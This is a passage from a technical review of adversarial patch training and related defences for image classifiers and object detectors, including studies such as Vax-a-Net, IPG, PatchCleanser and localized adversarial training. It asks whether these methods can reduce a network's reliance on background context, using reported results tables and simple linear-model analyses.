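Results on larger datasets give some support. In *Vax-a-Net*, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2020) fine-tuned three ImageNet classifiers on patches and report that all three kept their clean accuracy. One, Inception-ResNet-v2, went from 78.8% to 80.3%. In *IPG*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) trained an object detector on COCO, and its mean average precision barely changed, from 0.470 to 0.468. Its recall rose from 59.6% to 60.8% but its precision fell from 74.4% to 70.9%, so it found slightly more objects, but a larger share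 of its detections were false alarms.

Neither study repeats the method of Rao and colleagues on a larger scale. Gittings and colleagues started with trained classifiers and changed them in very small steps, while Lee and colleagues used a fixed set of 50 patches. Training a large classifier from scratch on patches tailored to each image might still lower its clean accuracy.

### The cost of one epoch

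Let N be the number of training images, a the share that receive a patch, T the number of pixel updates per patch, and d the number of directions the search tries after each update. One epoch then takes

$$\text{forward passes} = N\left[1 + aT(1+d)\right], \qquad \text{backward passes} = N\left[1 + aT\right]$$

The 1 in each formula represents the ordinary training update. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and half receive a patch, so a = 0.5. The table shows the formulas' results for CIFAR-10, assuming that a forward and a backward pass require equal computation, alongside the robust accuracies from Rao and colleagues.

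| Position in training | Pixel updates | Forward passes | Backward passes | Cost relative to normal training | CIFAR-10, robust | GTSRB, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patches | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Random | 25 | 675,000 | 675,000 | 13.5 | 36.7% | 83.6% |
| Random | 50 | 1,300,000 | 1,300,000 | 26 | 64.3% | 80.0% |
| One-direction search | 25 | 1,300,000 | 675,000 | 19.8 | 37.2% | 89.6% |
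| Four-direction search | 10 | 1,300,000 | 300,000 | 16 | 43.5% | 76.8% |
| Four-direction search | 25 | 3,175,000 | 675,000 | 38.5 | 54.9% | 89.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the best result came from random positions with 50 pixel updates, which took about two thirds as much computation as the full search. Rao and colleagues conclude that random positions may be the better choice when computation is limited. However, their comparison favoured random positions because they equalised only the forward passes. Training with random positions used twice as many backward passes as the one-direction search and more than four times as many as the short four-direction search.

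The results also differ between the two datasets. Doubling the number of pixel updates at random positions raised robust accuracy by 28 points on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by 4 points on GTSRB. Each setting was run only once, so it is hard to say which method is best. A sensible first attempt would use random positions and as many pixel updates as the available compute allows, then check whether a search improves the result.

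Scaling up from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet would require more than a thousand times as much computation per epoch for the same kind of network. ImageNet has 1.2 million training images, 24 times as many as CIFAR-10, and an image 224 pixels wide has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, reduced the computation needed to train object detectors on adversarial patches by using each backward pass twice, once to update the patch and once to update the network. To replace the position search, their program places a patch at random within an object's bounding box, divides the patch into smaller squares, and keeps the half with the largest gradients. Training then takes about as much computation as normal training. The drawback is that the network changes at every step, so the program never optimises a patch for long against the same version of the network.

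### Vax-a-Net's patch generator

Making a universal patch by optimisation can take several minutes, which is too slow to repeat for every batch. Gittings and colleagues instead trained a second network, called a generator, to make patches in under a second. The generator takes random numbers and a target class as input and produces a 64-by-64-pixel patch. The program crops the patch to a circle, rotates it by up to 45 degrees, scales it to between 1% and 25% of the image, and pastes it at a random position, which may be on the object.

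For the first 500 epochs, only the generator learns, until about 80% of its patches make the classifier name the target class. After that, the two networks take turns. The generator learns to fool the current classifier, and the classifier learns to resist the current generator. The classifier's loss for an image x with label y, a patched copy x' and a target class c is

$$L(x', y) + L(x, y) + 2\,L(w, c)$$

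where w is a real photograph of the target class. Without the last term, the classifier could resist a "wallaby" patch by never answering "wallaby". The whole process took two to three hours on one graphics card.

The researchers tested the classifiers on universal patches they made using Brown and colleagues' method. They made some against the original classifier and others against the defended one. The table gives the share of images each network classified correctly.

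| Network and patch size | Original network | Defended, patches made against the original | Defended, patches made against the defended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, 10% of the image | 4.1% | 64.2% | 41.0% |
| VGG-19, 25% | 0.6% | 49.5% | 14.7% |
| Inception-v3, 10% | 6.8% | 68.4% | 51.3% |
| Inception-v3, 25% | 1.4% | 54.1% | 23.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, 10% | 9.3% | 75.0% | 60.7% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, 25% | 2.3% | 64.2% | 35.0% |

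The last column is the fairer test, since a real attacker could also target the defended network. The gains there are smaller but still large, and they carry over to patches made by a different method. But the test used the same ten target classes as training, so it doesn't show how the networks would handle patches for other classes. Some of the errors with the largest patches probably occur because the patch covers the object.

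Gittings and colleagues also took 126 photographs of a printed "potpie" patch on or near real objects. The original VGG network classified 84 of the photographs as "potpie" and 9 correctly. The defended network classified 5 as "potpie" and 71 correctly. The researchers used a single patch, apparently made against the original network, so this result corresponds to the easier column of the table.

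### Incremental Patch Generation

Making a varied set of patches before training also saves time. Lee and colleagues did this with Incremental Patch Generation (IPG), which they tested on a YOLOv5 object detector, not a classifier. Their patches make the detector miss objects.

The usual method optimises one patch over all available images. IPG draws a random subset of about 550 images, optimises the patch on it for 200 epochs, and saves a copy. It then draws another subset, resets the learning rate, and continues optimising the same patch. IPG took 112.6 hours to make 25 patches, or 4.5 hours each, while the usual method took 49.4 hours to make one. The detector missed 60.0% of objects on average with the IPG patches and 66.9% with the patch made by the usual method.

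The researchers then trained the detector on 50 IPG patches, again with equal numbers of clean and patched images. The share of objects it missed fell from 62.1% to 16.2% on those patches. But the training helped little against new patches made to attack the trained detector, which still missed 58.8% of objects.

Even the improvement on familiar patches is hard to interpret. The detector scored 0.755 in mean average precision on images with these patches but only 0.468 on clean images. Patches should not make detection easier, so the patch test probably used easier images or ones from training. Squares of random noise also made the original detector miss 52.5% of objects, so the optimised pixels added only about 10 percentage points to its miss rate. The other misses came from patches hiding objects or from objects the detector would have missed anyway.

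IPG patches may still be useful for starting training or for testing a network. But a fixed set goes out of date as soon as the network learns to resist it.

### Weak attacks overstate robustness

If the program stops optimising a patch too early, a network can look robust only because it hasn't been tested against a patch that fools it. To show how large this error can be, Rao and colleagues attacked networks on CIFAR-10 with patches at random positions, making three attempts per image and varying the number of pixel updates.

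| Training | 10 updates | 25 updates | 100 updates | 500 updates | 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Squares of random pixels | 45.3% | 23.9% | 6.2% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Adversarial patches, random position | 83.6% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 62.1% | 42.8% |

In the last row, robust accuracy hardly changes up to 100 updates and then falls by 39 points. A tester who stopped at 100 would wrongly conclude that the attack had already found the worst patches. Accuracy was still falling between 500 and 1,000 updates, so even the strongest results from Rao and colleagues may be too optimistic.

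A weak attack can also hide differences between training methods. Against an attack with 50 updates, three attempts and the four-direction search, the three networks that trained on random or searched positions all had robust accuracies between 74% and 76%. Against the stronger attack, their accuracies were 36.7%, 37.2% and 54.9%.

A tester should therefore keep adding updates and restarts well after the attack first stops improving. Networks can also become hard to attack with gradients without becoming robust, so it helps to also test them with patches made against other networks and with a search that does not use gradients. If either causes more errors than the gradient attack, the gradient attack was too weak.

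### Overfitting to position, size and texture

The fixed-position network on GTSRB is the plainest case of overfitting, and moving the patch was enough to expose it.

Patch size is harder to deal with. Rao and colleagues trained and tested their networks with patches of the same size, so their main results do not show how the networks would handle larger ones. Training on larger patches can fail. When Li and colleagues doubled the patch size in training, their detector learned slowly and became much less robust to several kinds of attack. They suspect the network lacked the capacity for the harder task and the large patches covered too much of the object. Their patches lay on the objects, so the second explanation would not apply to off-object patches.

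Li and colleagues also tested adversarial textures, which are patterns that cover most of a person's clothing. Detectors trained only on small patches did poorly against them, so the researchers added a faint norm-bounded perturbation over the whole image during training, along with the patches. The resulting detector reached 60.2% average precision against one texture attack, 29.7 points better than the best earlier defence, and 56.4% against another.

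This gap could easily go unnoticed. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) reviews earlier defences against physical attacks and finds that, as far as its authors know, researchers had tested all of them only on patches.

### Patches that were not in training

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that unfamiliar patches are still a problem, although most of these studies concern object detectors or programs that look for patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that defences can overfit when they are trained on only a few kinds of patch. Retraining them on a more varied collection improved their results, even on patches outside that collection.

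In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained classifiers to detect whether an image contains a patch, using one of the ten patches from Pintor and colleagues at a time. The best accuracy was about 99% on the patch a classifier was trained on. On the other nine patches, the best average accuracy was 79.9% for COCO images and 76.9% for ImageNet images. Guessing would give 50% if the tests had equal numbers of clean and patched images. They warn that near-perfect results on familiar patches can give a false sense of security.

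Training on one patch is an extreme case, and recognising a patch is a different task from naming an object despite it. On the other hand, all ten patches came from the same method and the same three networks, and differed mainly in their target class, so patches from an unrelated method could be harder still. A patch-trained classifier needs a similar test that leaves whole families of patches out of training, such as those with a certain shape, size, target class or optimisation method.

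Printed patches also differ from pasted ones. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) photographed real patches in seven scenes and compared the results with two simulations. Attack success in a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene agreed with the photographs 99.3% of the time, compared with 93.5% for flat patches pasted onto images. In close views from a steep angle, the flat patches often succeeded in simulation, while the real ones almost never did. Tests with flat patches can therefore make a network look less robust to printed patches than it is. This matters for security but much less for context dependence, because patches made only for training don't need to work when printed.

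### Certified defences

Every robust accuracy given so far depends on the attacks that researchers tried, so a better attack could lower it. A certified defence proves that no patch up to a stated size can change the classifier's answer for a particular image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) does this by covering parts of the image with blank masks and running an ordinary classifier on the masked images.

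The masks overlap so that any patch up to the stated size lies completely inside at least one of them. For a patch covering 3% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, nine masks of 100 by 100 pixels are enough. The program classifies the image once with each mask. If all nine answers agree, it returns that answer. If they disagree, it takes each masked image that gave a minority answer and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If a minority answer stays the same under all the second masks, the program returns it. Otherwise, it returns the majority answer.

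The proof requires only that the classifier label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker then adds a patch, one of the first masks hides it completely, and the classifier labels that masked copy correctly under every second mask. A copy that the classifier mislabels can't keep its wrong label under every second mask, because one of them hides the patch and restores the right label. The program therefore returns the right label whatever the patch looks like.

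On ImageNet, PatchCleanser had a clean accuracy of 83.9% and certified 62.1% of test images against a square patch covering 2% of the image at any position. These results do not show whether it is a stronger defence than patch training, because the 62.1% is a lower limit on accuracy under attack, the robust accuracies from Rao and colleagues are upper limits, and the datasets and patch sizes differ. PatchCleanser needs at least nine forward passes per image with this set of masks, whereas a patch-trained classifier needs one. PatchCleanser's guarantee does not hold if the patch is larger than the defender assumed.

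Training can raise the number of certified images. PatchCleanser trains its classifier on images with two masks at random positions. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) instead chose the masks that raised the loss most, much as Rao and colleagues chose positions for patches. They picked the first mask that raised the loss most, then the second that raised it most when added to the first. This takes 17 forward passes instead of the 81 needed to try every ordered pair. For a patch covering 3% of the image, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 58.1% to 62.3%.

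This kind of training could make the classifier rely more on context. The masks that raise the loss most will often hide the object, and the classifier can then give the right label only by using the surroundings. A classifier that recognises a hidden cow from the grass around it would pass the certification test for that image and still fail on a cow at the beach.

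## Directing the training at the surroundings

Training on images with hidden objects can increase a network's reliance on context, but altering only the context should reduce it. The object stays intact while the context becomes less reliable, so the network can lower its loss by shifting weight from the surroundings to the object.

### Attacks that leave the object intact

In a convolutional network, the object and the context contribute to the score in the same way, as *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) points out, and ordinary training does not distinguish between them. An object mask can build this distinction into adversarial training. If o is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the objective becomes

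$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(\theta,\; x + (1-o)\odot\delta,\; y\big)\right]$$

Multiplying by 1 − o cancels any change to the object.

The two-cue example shows how this changes the weights. Each cue is +1 when it points to the right class and −1 when it points to the wrong one. The score for the right class is a times the object cue plus b times the context cue. Suppose an attacker can shift the context cue by up to ε towards the wrong class but cannot change the object cue. The table gives the weights a and b that minimise the cross-entropy.

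| Attack strength, ε | Object weight, a | Context weight, b | Cue that decides conflicts on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 2.94 | Context |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.95 | Object, narrowly |
| 0.9 or more | 2.20 | 0 | Object |

The context cue averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 in the training data, so a shift of that size cancels it completely. A weaker attack only reduces the weight on the cue. Real networks are more flexible than this model because they can learn to recognise an attacked background and still rely on an ordinary one.

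Training with patches that may cover the object, like those of Rao and colleagues, also makes the network more tolerant of occlusion. This helps it recognise a cow behind a fence, but can lead it to identify the cow from the surrounding field.

Adversarially chosen occlusion can also fall on the background, however. In *Adversarial Masking for Self-Supervised Learning* (2022), one network learned from unlabelled images while another selected which regions to hide. The masks tended to cover backgrounds, and networks trained this way did better than their baselines on every version of the ImageNet-9 background test.

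Attacking the whole image also fails to direct training at the context. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) found larger background gaps in networks trained against norm-bounded perturbations of the whole image than in ordinary networks. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports exceptions when the perturbations are smaller. The larger gaps may arise because whole-image attacks damage the object's fine detail but leave broad areas of grass or water recognisable.

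### Localized adversarial training

Rothberg, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*, confined the attack to the background. They used norm-bounded perturbations, not patches, and first tested whether background changes alone could fool Inception v3. They used a detector to draw a box around the object in each of nine photographs, then ran projected gradient descent, allowing changes only outside the box.

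The network's average confidence in the right class fell from 0.71 to 0.0002, and the right class was never among its top ten answers. It labelled a triceratops "coral reef" and a shark "parachute". Some boxes didn't cover the whole object, so the attack also altered a few object pixels. The test also used only nine photographs, one of which the network had misclassified before the attack.

For training, the program repeats these steps for every batch:

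1. Compute adversarial noise for each whole image by projected gradient descent against the current network.
2. Build a matrix of the same size as the image, with the value ε where a pixel may change and 0 where it may not.
3. Clip the noisy image so that no pixel differs from the original by more than its value in the matrix, which restores the protected pixels.
4. Replace the original image with the altered one and train the network on the altered batch with the true labels.

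The order of the first three steps may weaken the attack. The search optimises the noise as if the object will change too, but clipping then removes the changes to the object. The remaining noise may not be the most harmful for the background alone. Applying the limits after every step of the search, as the attack on Inception v3 seems to have done, avoids this problem.

In the training experiments, Rothberg and colleagues left the middle pixels of each image unaltered instead of using boxes or outlines. For each dataset, they trained three small networks, each with two convolutional layers, for 100,000 steps. They trained one on ordinary images, one on images with noise everywhere, and one on images with noise only outside the middle. The search took 100 steps, with ε = 0.3. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is almost a third of the range and easily visible.

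The table gives the cross-entropy loss, where lower is better.

| Training images | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, background attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, background attack | CIFAR-10, whole-image attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0414 | 61.80 | 0.2144 | 2.96 | 54.00 |
| Noise everywhere | 0.0579 | 0.21 | 0.4049 | 0.52 | 2.34 |
| Noise outside the middle | 0.0396 | 0.23 | 0.2109 | 0.23 | 45.37 |

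Training with noise across the whole image raised the loss on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by 89%, while training with noise only outside the middle lowered it by 1.6%. Confining the attack avoided the usual drop in performance on ordinary images, at least in these small networks. The reductions of 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and 4.4% on MNIST are too small to establish an improvement, since the paper reports only one result per method, with no measure of variation between runs. A network can also lower its loss by becoming more confident, without classifying more images correctly.

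MNIST is of little use for studying context because its handwritten digits all have the same plain black background. CIFAR-10 has real backgrounds, but its images are only 32 pixels wide and the objects often fill most of the frame. When they do, a protected square in the middle leaves legs, wings and wheels open to attack, and the training partly teaches the network to resist noise on the object.

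The CIFAR-10 results also call for caution because the accuracy reported for the ordinary network before the attack seems too high. That network has two convolutional layers and is listed at 95.17%, whereas the 20-layer network that Rao and colleagues trained reached 90.3%. The smaller network should not do better, so its accuracy may have been measured on images it had trained on. In any case, Rothberg and colleagues never replaced a background with a different natural one, so their results concern robustness to noise outside the middle of the image, not context dependence.

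### Adversarial noise over a marked region

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, came closer to a test of context dependence. Each training image had a mask showing which pixels the classifier should ignore. They added the loss on the ordinary image to the loss on a copy with adversarial noise in the masked region, and optimised the noise for seven steps. They tried noise limits from 0.03 to 5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest limits don't restrict the noise in practice, so it resembles a patch that fills the whole region.

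The researchers tested the method on three sets of photographs. The first showed healthy and diseased leaves in a nutrient solution that ordinary networks used as a cue, and the masks marked everything except the leaf. The second showed skin lesions. About half the harmless ones had a coloured sticker beside them, and the masks marked the sticker. The third contained about 600 ImageNet photographs from six classes.

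| Training | Leaves, worst class | Skin lesions, worst group | ImageNet subset, accuracy | ImageNet subset, sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.8% | 55.9% | 96.4% | 47.9 |
| Random noise in the region | 64.5% | 55.2% | – | – |
| Penalty on gradients from the region | 68.2% | 60.2% | 88.3% | 52.5 |
| Adversarial noise in the region | 78.5% | 64.4% | 93.8% | 58.7 |
| Adversarial noise and penalty | 76.7% | 67.5% | 94.6% | 65.0 |

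The gain of 23.7 points on leaves is far larger than the variation across three runs. Random noise produced 9.7 of those points, so optimising the noise added another 14. The test images had a uniform average colour in place of the background. The network therefore became better at recognising leaves without their usual background, but the test does not show how it would handle a misleading one.

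The sensitivity score rises when noise on the marked region does less harm than noise on the object. A network trained to withstand noise in that region will therefore score well, even if it still relies on natural scenery there.

The skin lesions provide a better check, because Heo and colleagues also removed the stickers from the test images by painting over them with their average colour. The network trained on adversarial noise classified 99.0% of these harmless lesions correctly with the sticker but only 62.2% without it. It had learned to withstand noise on the sticker but still treated the sticker as evidence that a lesion was harmless. The 62.2% figure has a standard deviation of 17 points over three runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. With a related method that trains against a bound on all permitted changes, accuracy fell less, from 98.5% to 81.6%, with similar variation.

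Their analysis of a simple linear model suggests that large contexts are especially hard to suppress. Suppose D irrelevant features each reveal the label exactly, while one relevant feature reveals it with a noise variance of 1/K. After training with independent random noise of variance 1 on the irrelevant features, the weight on the relevant feature is

$$w_{\text{relevant}} = \frac{K}{K+D}$$

With K = 10, this is 0.5 for 10 irrelevant features and about 0.01 for 1,000. Noise averages out over many features, so the model can still predict the label from the context. An adversary can prevent this by coordinating its changes, but finding the worst changes also gets harder as the region grows.

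Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, changed the adversary's goal. They search for the noise in the marked region that most changes the network's gradients there, and train the network to keep those gradients small despite that noise. Accuracy on the worst class of leaves rose from 52.5% to 79.2%, and on the worst group of skin lesions from 51.7% to 66.7%. These gains are similar to those of Heo and colleagues.

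### A penalty on gradients from outside the object's box

Saha and colleagues tried to protect the YOLOv2 detector from off-object patches by limiting its use of context, without showing it any patches in training. For each detected object, they measure how strongly the score y for its category responds to the features A at each position (i, j) of an intermediate layer, adding up over the layer's channels k:

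$$\beta_{ij} = \sum_k \left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right|, \qquad \hat{\beta}_{ij} = \frac{\beta_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\beta_{ij}}, \qquad L_{\text{context}} = -\sum_{(i,j)\in B}\hat{\beta}_{ij}$$

B is the object's bounding box. The normalised values sum to 1, so the extra loss is lowest when all the influence comes from inside the box. The researchers added this extra loss to the detector's usual loss with equal weight.

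They compared this with several alternatives. One was out-of-context training, in which they cut an object from one photograph, pasted it into another at the same position and blurred its edges. Another version of the penalty used gradients at the pixels instead of at the intermediate layer. They also tried adversarial training on patches optimised for 30 or 2,000 steps. The table gives mean average precision on new photographs, with one universal patch per category made separately against each detector.

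| Training | Without patch | With patch | Loss from patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9 | 56.2 | 20.6 |
| Penalty at an intermediate layer | 76.1 | 64.8 | 11.3 |
| Penalty at the pixels | 65.8 | 49.0 | 16.8 |
| Objects pasted out of context | 65.7 | 60.4 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial patches, 30 steps | 70.5 | 50.5 | 20.0 |
| Adversarial patches, 2,000 steps | 64.0 | 41.6 | 22.5 |

The penalty at the intermediate layer raised the detector's score by 8.6 points under attack and lowered it by 0.8 points otherwise. The gain was 5.9 points against patches tailored to each photograph. Out-of-context training made the detector less sensitive to the patch but lowered its score on ordinary photographs by 11.2 points. The penalty's average loss was small, but potted plants lost 5.1 points and bottles lost 3.3, and these were already the two hardest categories for the detector. That would fit the finding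 that context matters most when an object is hard to recognise on its own.

The penalty, which the researchers applied at the sixteenth layer, probably restricts distant context more than nearby context. Their test with smaller filters showed that corner patches affect distant objects through later layers. But by layer 16, a feature inside the box has already combined information from pixels just outside the box, and the penalty treats that feature as part of the object.

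Heo and colleagues raise a more general problem with gradient penalties. A small gradient means that small changes to the context have little effect on the answer, but a large change could still have a considerable effect unless the network is very smooth. New backgrounds and patches with no limit on contrast are both large changes.

To see which regions the detector used, Saha and colleagues modified Grad-CAM. The original method averages the gradients over all positions, and in one photograph it highlighted three boats when used to explain the detection of one. Their version multiplies gradients and features at each position before adding up the channels, so the map stays close to the detected object. In their examples, the detector with the penalty relied less on regions outside the object. But Saha and colleagues give no average over many images, and the maps use the same kind of gradient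 that the penalty had moved into the box. Some improvement in the maps was therefore almost guaranteed, even if the detector would still respond to a change of background.

### Combining the tested parts

No published experiment appears to have trained an image classifier on off-object patches to reduce its reliance on context. Heo and colleagues had that aim but used noise over the whole marked region. The two adversarially trained detectors in the table above were trained with patches kept off the objects, but for security, and both did worse than the ordinary detector whether or not a patch was present. This result is discouraging, but the evidence is weak. The researchers included these detectors only for completeness, and making patches was so slow that the 2,000-step attack ran for almost six days. The detectors' low scores without a patch also suggest that the training itself went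 badly.

A classifier experiment could combine the patch-training loop of Rao and colleagues with an object mask:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta,x,y)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{m,\,p\,:\,\sum m\odot o=0} L\big(\theta,(1-m)\odot x+m\odot p,\,y\big)\right]$$

For each image, the program would pick a random position where the patch does not cover the object, then optimise the patch and train the classifier as in that loop. Researchers have tested each part separately, but not the combination.

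The combination might even increase the weight the network puts on grass. A patch covering 5% of the image leaves most of the meadow visible, and because the meadow still indicates the right class in most training images, the network can use it to offset the patch's signal. Larger patches, or several at once, would leave less of the context untouched. Filling the whole context with optimised pixels would leave none untouched, but the network could still learn to ignore only that texture.

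Two comparison networks would make the result easier to interpret. One would train on images with squares of random pixels in the same positions as the patches, to separate the effect of optimising the patches from the effect of more varied images. The other would train on images with optimised patches that may cover the object. If the off-object patches work as intended, the network trained on them should depend less on natural context than either comparison network.

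### Masks, boxes and errors in them

A bounding box takes less work to draw than an outline, but it also shields some of the context from attack. In the photographs used by *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), boxes covered about 32.7% of the image, and the object filled about 58.1% of its box. Objects therefore filled about 19% of the image, and the boxes shielded roughly a sixth of the context. A network could still learn to use that sixth, which lies right beside the object.

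Errors in the other direction seem to be worse. Ghitu and colleagues corrupted the masks for two artificial datasets in which a small square in the corner revealed the label. Expanding the region to be ignored onto the object did the most damage, because training then suppressed useful evidence too. Shifting the region also did harm, but shrinking it had little effect. It is therefore safer to draw an object mask slightly too large than too small, and a box or an outline with a few pixels of margin is a reasonable choice when exact masks are unavailable. Shrinking the ignored region may do more harm with real scenery than with a corner square, since the strip of grass left out of the region looks like the rest of the field.

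Ghitu and colleagues report that their approach can work with masks for only 20% of the training images, and they advise prioritising the quality of masks over their number. The masked images should still cover every important kind of context. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes earlier evidence that suppressing one shortcut can make a network rely more on another, so masks that mark only grass might increase its reliance on fences.

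Automatic masks also need checking. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) mentions a method that estimates the object's region from class activation maps. If the classifier behind such a map relies on water to recognise ships, the map may mark water as part of the ship, and the training would then preserve the cue it is meant to weaken.

A simple way to find out how much mask errors matter is to deliberately damage some good masks and retrain the classifier. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses erosion, dilation, shifts, missing regions and false regions to test a method that removes cues when the classifier is in use. The same five types of damage would suit a training experiment.

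### Full frames and several objects

An object that fills the frame may leave no room for a patch. The program can then shrink the patch, shrink the whole photograph and pad its edges, or leave the image unpatched. Leaving it unpatched is simplest, and such an image contains little context anyway, but this is risky if objects in some classes fill the frame more often than others. If patches appear in most pictures of birds and hardly any of buses, a patch becomes evidence for "bird", and training adds a new spurious correlation. The share of patched images should therefore be about the same in every class.

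When an image contains several labelled objects, what counts as context depends on how many of them the classifier must identify. If it must identify all of them, a patch has to avoid every one, because hiding a person while keeping the label "person" would teach the classifier to infer people from nearby skis. If it must identify only one, the other objects are context, and a patch may cover them.

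Attacking scenery and neighbouring objects separately can also help. *Inference Dynamics* does something similar with UrbanCars, a dataset in which a car appears with a second object. Its background mask leaves out both, so changing the scenery affects neither. For skis and people, one set of training images could have patches only on the snow and another only on the person, with the skis intact in both. Comparing the two would show whether the network had been relying on the snow or the person.

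## Checking whether patch robustness carries over to ordinary images

Patch training makes a classifier depend less on natural context only if what the network learns about patches also applies to backgrounds like grass and sand. The two-cue example shows when that would happen.

### Patches in the two-cue example

In that example, the object cue is right 90% of the time and the context cue 95% of the time, so the context decides every conflict. Suppose a patch replaces the context cue in a share q of the training images and always points to the wrong class. The context cue is then right with probability

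$$0.95\,(1-q)$$

This falls below 90% once q exceeds 1 − 0.90/0.95, or about 5.3%, and above that threshold the object determines the prediction. Unclear objects require more patches; if an object is blurred and its cue is right only 70% of the time, q must exceed 26%. With half of the images patched, as in the training loop of Rao and colleagues, the context cue would be right 47.5% of the time. Its log-odds would fall from 2.94 to −0.10, so the network would almost ignore it.

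This calculation holds only if the network cannot tell a patch from natural context. If it can, it may learn one rule for patched images and another for the rest. In unpatched images, the context cue is still right 95% of the time and keeps its log-odds of 2.94, however many other images contain patches. In patched images, the network can ignore the patch and use the object. (With only two classes, a recognisable patch would even give away the right answer, because it always points to the other class. With many classes it rules out only one of them, so the table below assumes that the network ignores it.)

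The table gives the accuracy of each rule when a quarter of the training images contain patches.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Patch training, patches look like context | Patch training, patches recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Patched | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Same-class backgrounds | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Random-class backgrounds | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| **Background gap** | **50 points** | **0 points** | **50 points** |

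Patch robustness is the same in the last two columns, so it cannot show which rule a network has learned, but the background gap can. In a real network, cues vary in strength, so the gap would shrink gradually instead of dropping from 50 to 0.

Clean accuracy also differs between the two rules, because a network that stops using context loses some useful information. Rao and colleagues found no loss of clean accuracy, which is consistent with a network that recognises patches and still uses the background. But this is weak evidence, because context adds little when the objects are clear.

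### How easily a network can recognise patches

The network may also recognise only some of the patches. If it recognises a share s of them, the context cue's reliability in the images where it notices no patch is

$$\frac{0.95\,(1-q)}{1-qs}$$

If 10% of the images are patched, recognising half of the patches is enough to keep this at 90%. If 50% are patched, the network has to recognise more than about 94% of the patches. Patching a large share of the images therefore makes it harder for the network to learn separate rules.

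Even 94% may be easy to reach, since Kumar and Agarwal's detectors were about 99% accurate on the patch used to train them. The skin-lesion network of Heo and colleagues is a real example of separate rules, since it withstood noise on the stickers but still relied on ordinary stickers.

Optimising new patches throughout training counteracts this. Once the network discounts the patches it recognises, the search tends to find ones it does not recognise. However, nothing in the search makes the patches resemble grass or water, and a small square may be unable to imitate a meadow.

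### Why adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds

Adversarial training with norm-bounded perturbations has more evidence behind it than patch training does. Its effects on context dependence suggest that patch training could cause similar problems, but the two methods differ too much to assume that it does.

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* analyses a linear model that predicts a number Y from a list of features X:

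$$Y = \langle X, \theta^{\text{opt}}\rangle + W$$

The angle brackets denote the sum of each feature times its weight, and W is random noise. Some features belong to the object and others to the background. They follow a joint Gaussian distribution in which object and background features can be correlated, but the ideal weights θ^opt are zero for the background.

An attacker changes the features by up to a budget ε, which can shift the model's prediction by at most ε‖θ‖\*. The norm ‖θ‖\* measures the size of the weights in a way that depends on how the budget is defined. The attacker always shifts the prediction away from Y, so the worst squared error is the square of the original error's absolute size plus ε‖θ‖\*. Because the original error is Gaussian with some variance σ_θ², its average absolute size is √(2/π) σ_θ. The average loss under attack is therefore

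$$L(\theta) = \sigma_\theta^2 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\epsilon\,\sigma_\theta\lVert\theta\rVert_* + \epsilon^2\lVert\theta\rVert_*^2$$

The ideal weights minimise the loss when there is no attack (ε = 0). An attack raises the loss more when the weights are large, and the model can sometimes make them smaller by using both object and background features.

A small example, not from the paper, shows when sharing weight between features helps. Suppose one object feature and one background feature always have the same value. A model then makes the same predictions whether it puts a weight of 1 on the object feature or ½ on each. The table shows how far an attacker with a budget of 1 can shift those predictions.

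| Attack | All weight on the object | Weight split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the total change (ℓ1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Limit on the total squared change (ℓ2) | 1 | 0.71 |
| Limit on each feature separately (ℓ∞) | 1 | 1 |
| Patch that covers either feature | 1 | 0.5 |
| Patch that covers only the object | 1 | 0.5 |
| Patch that covers only the background | 0 | 0.5 |

Under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack, splitting the weight between the two features forces the attacker to spread the budget, so the model benefits from using the background. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the attacker can change both features by the full budget, so splitting the weight doesn't help. Using the background can still help if its feature has a larger scale. For example, if its values were three times as large, a weight of ⅓ on the background alone would give the same predictions, and the attacker could shift them only a third as much.

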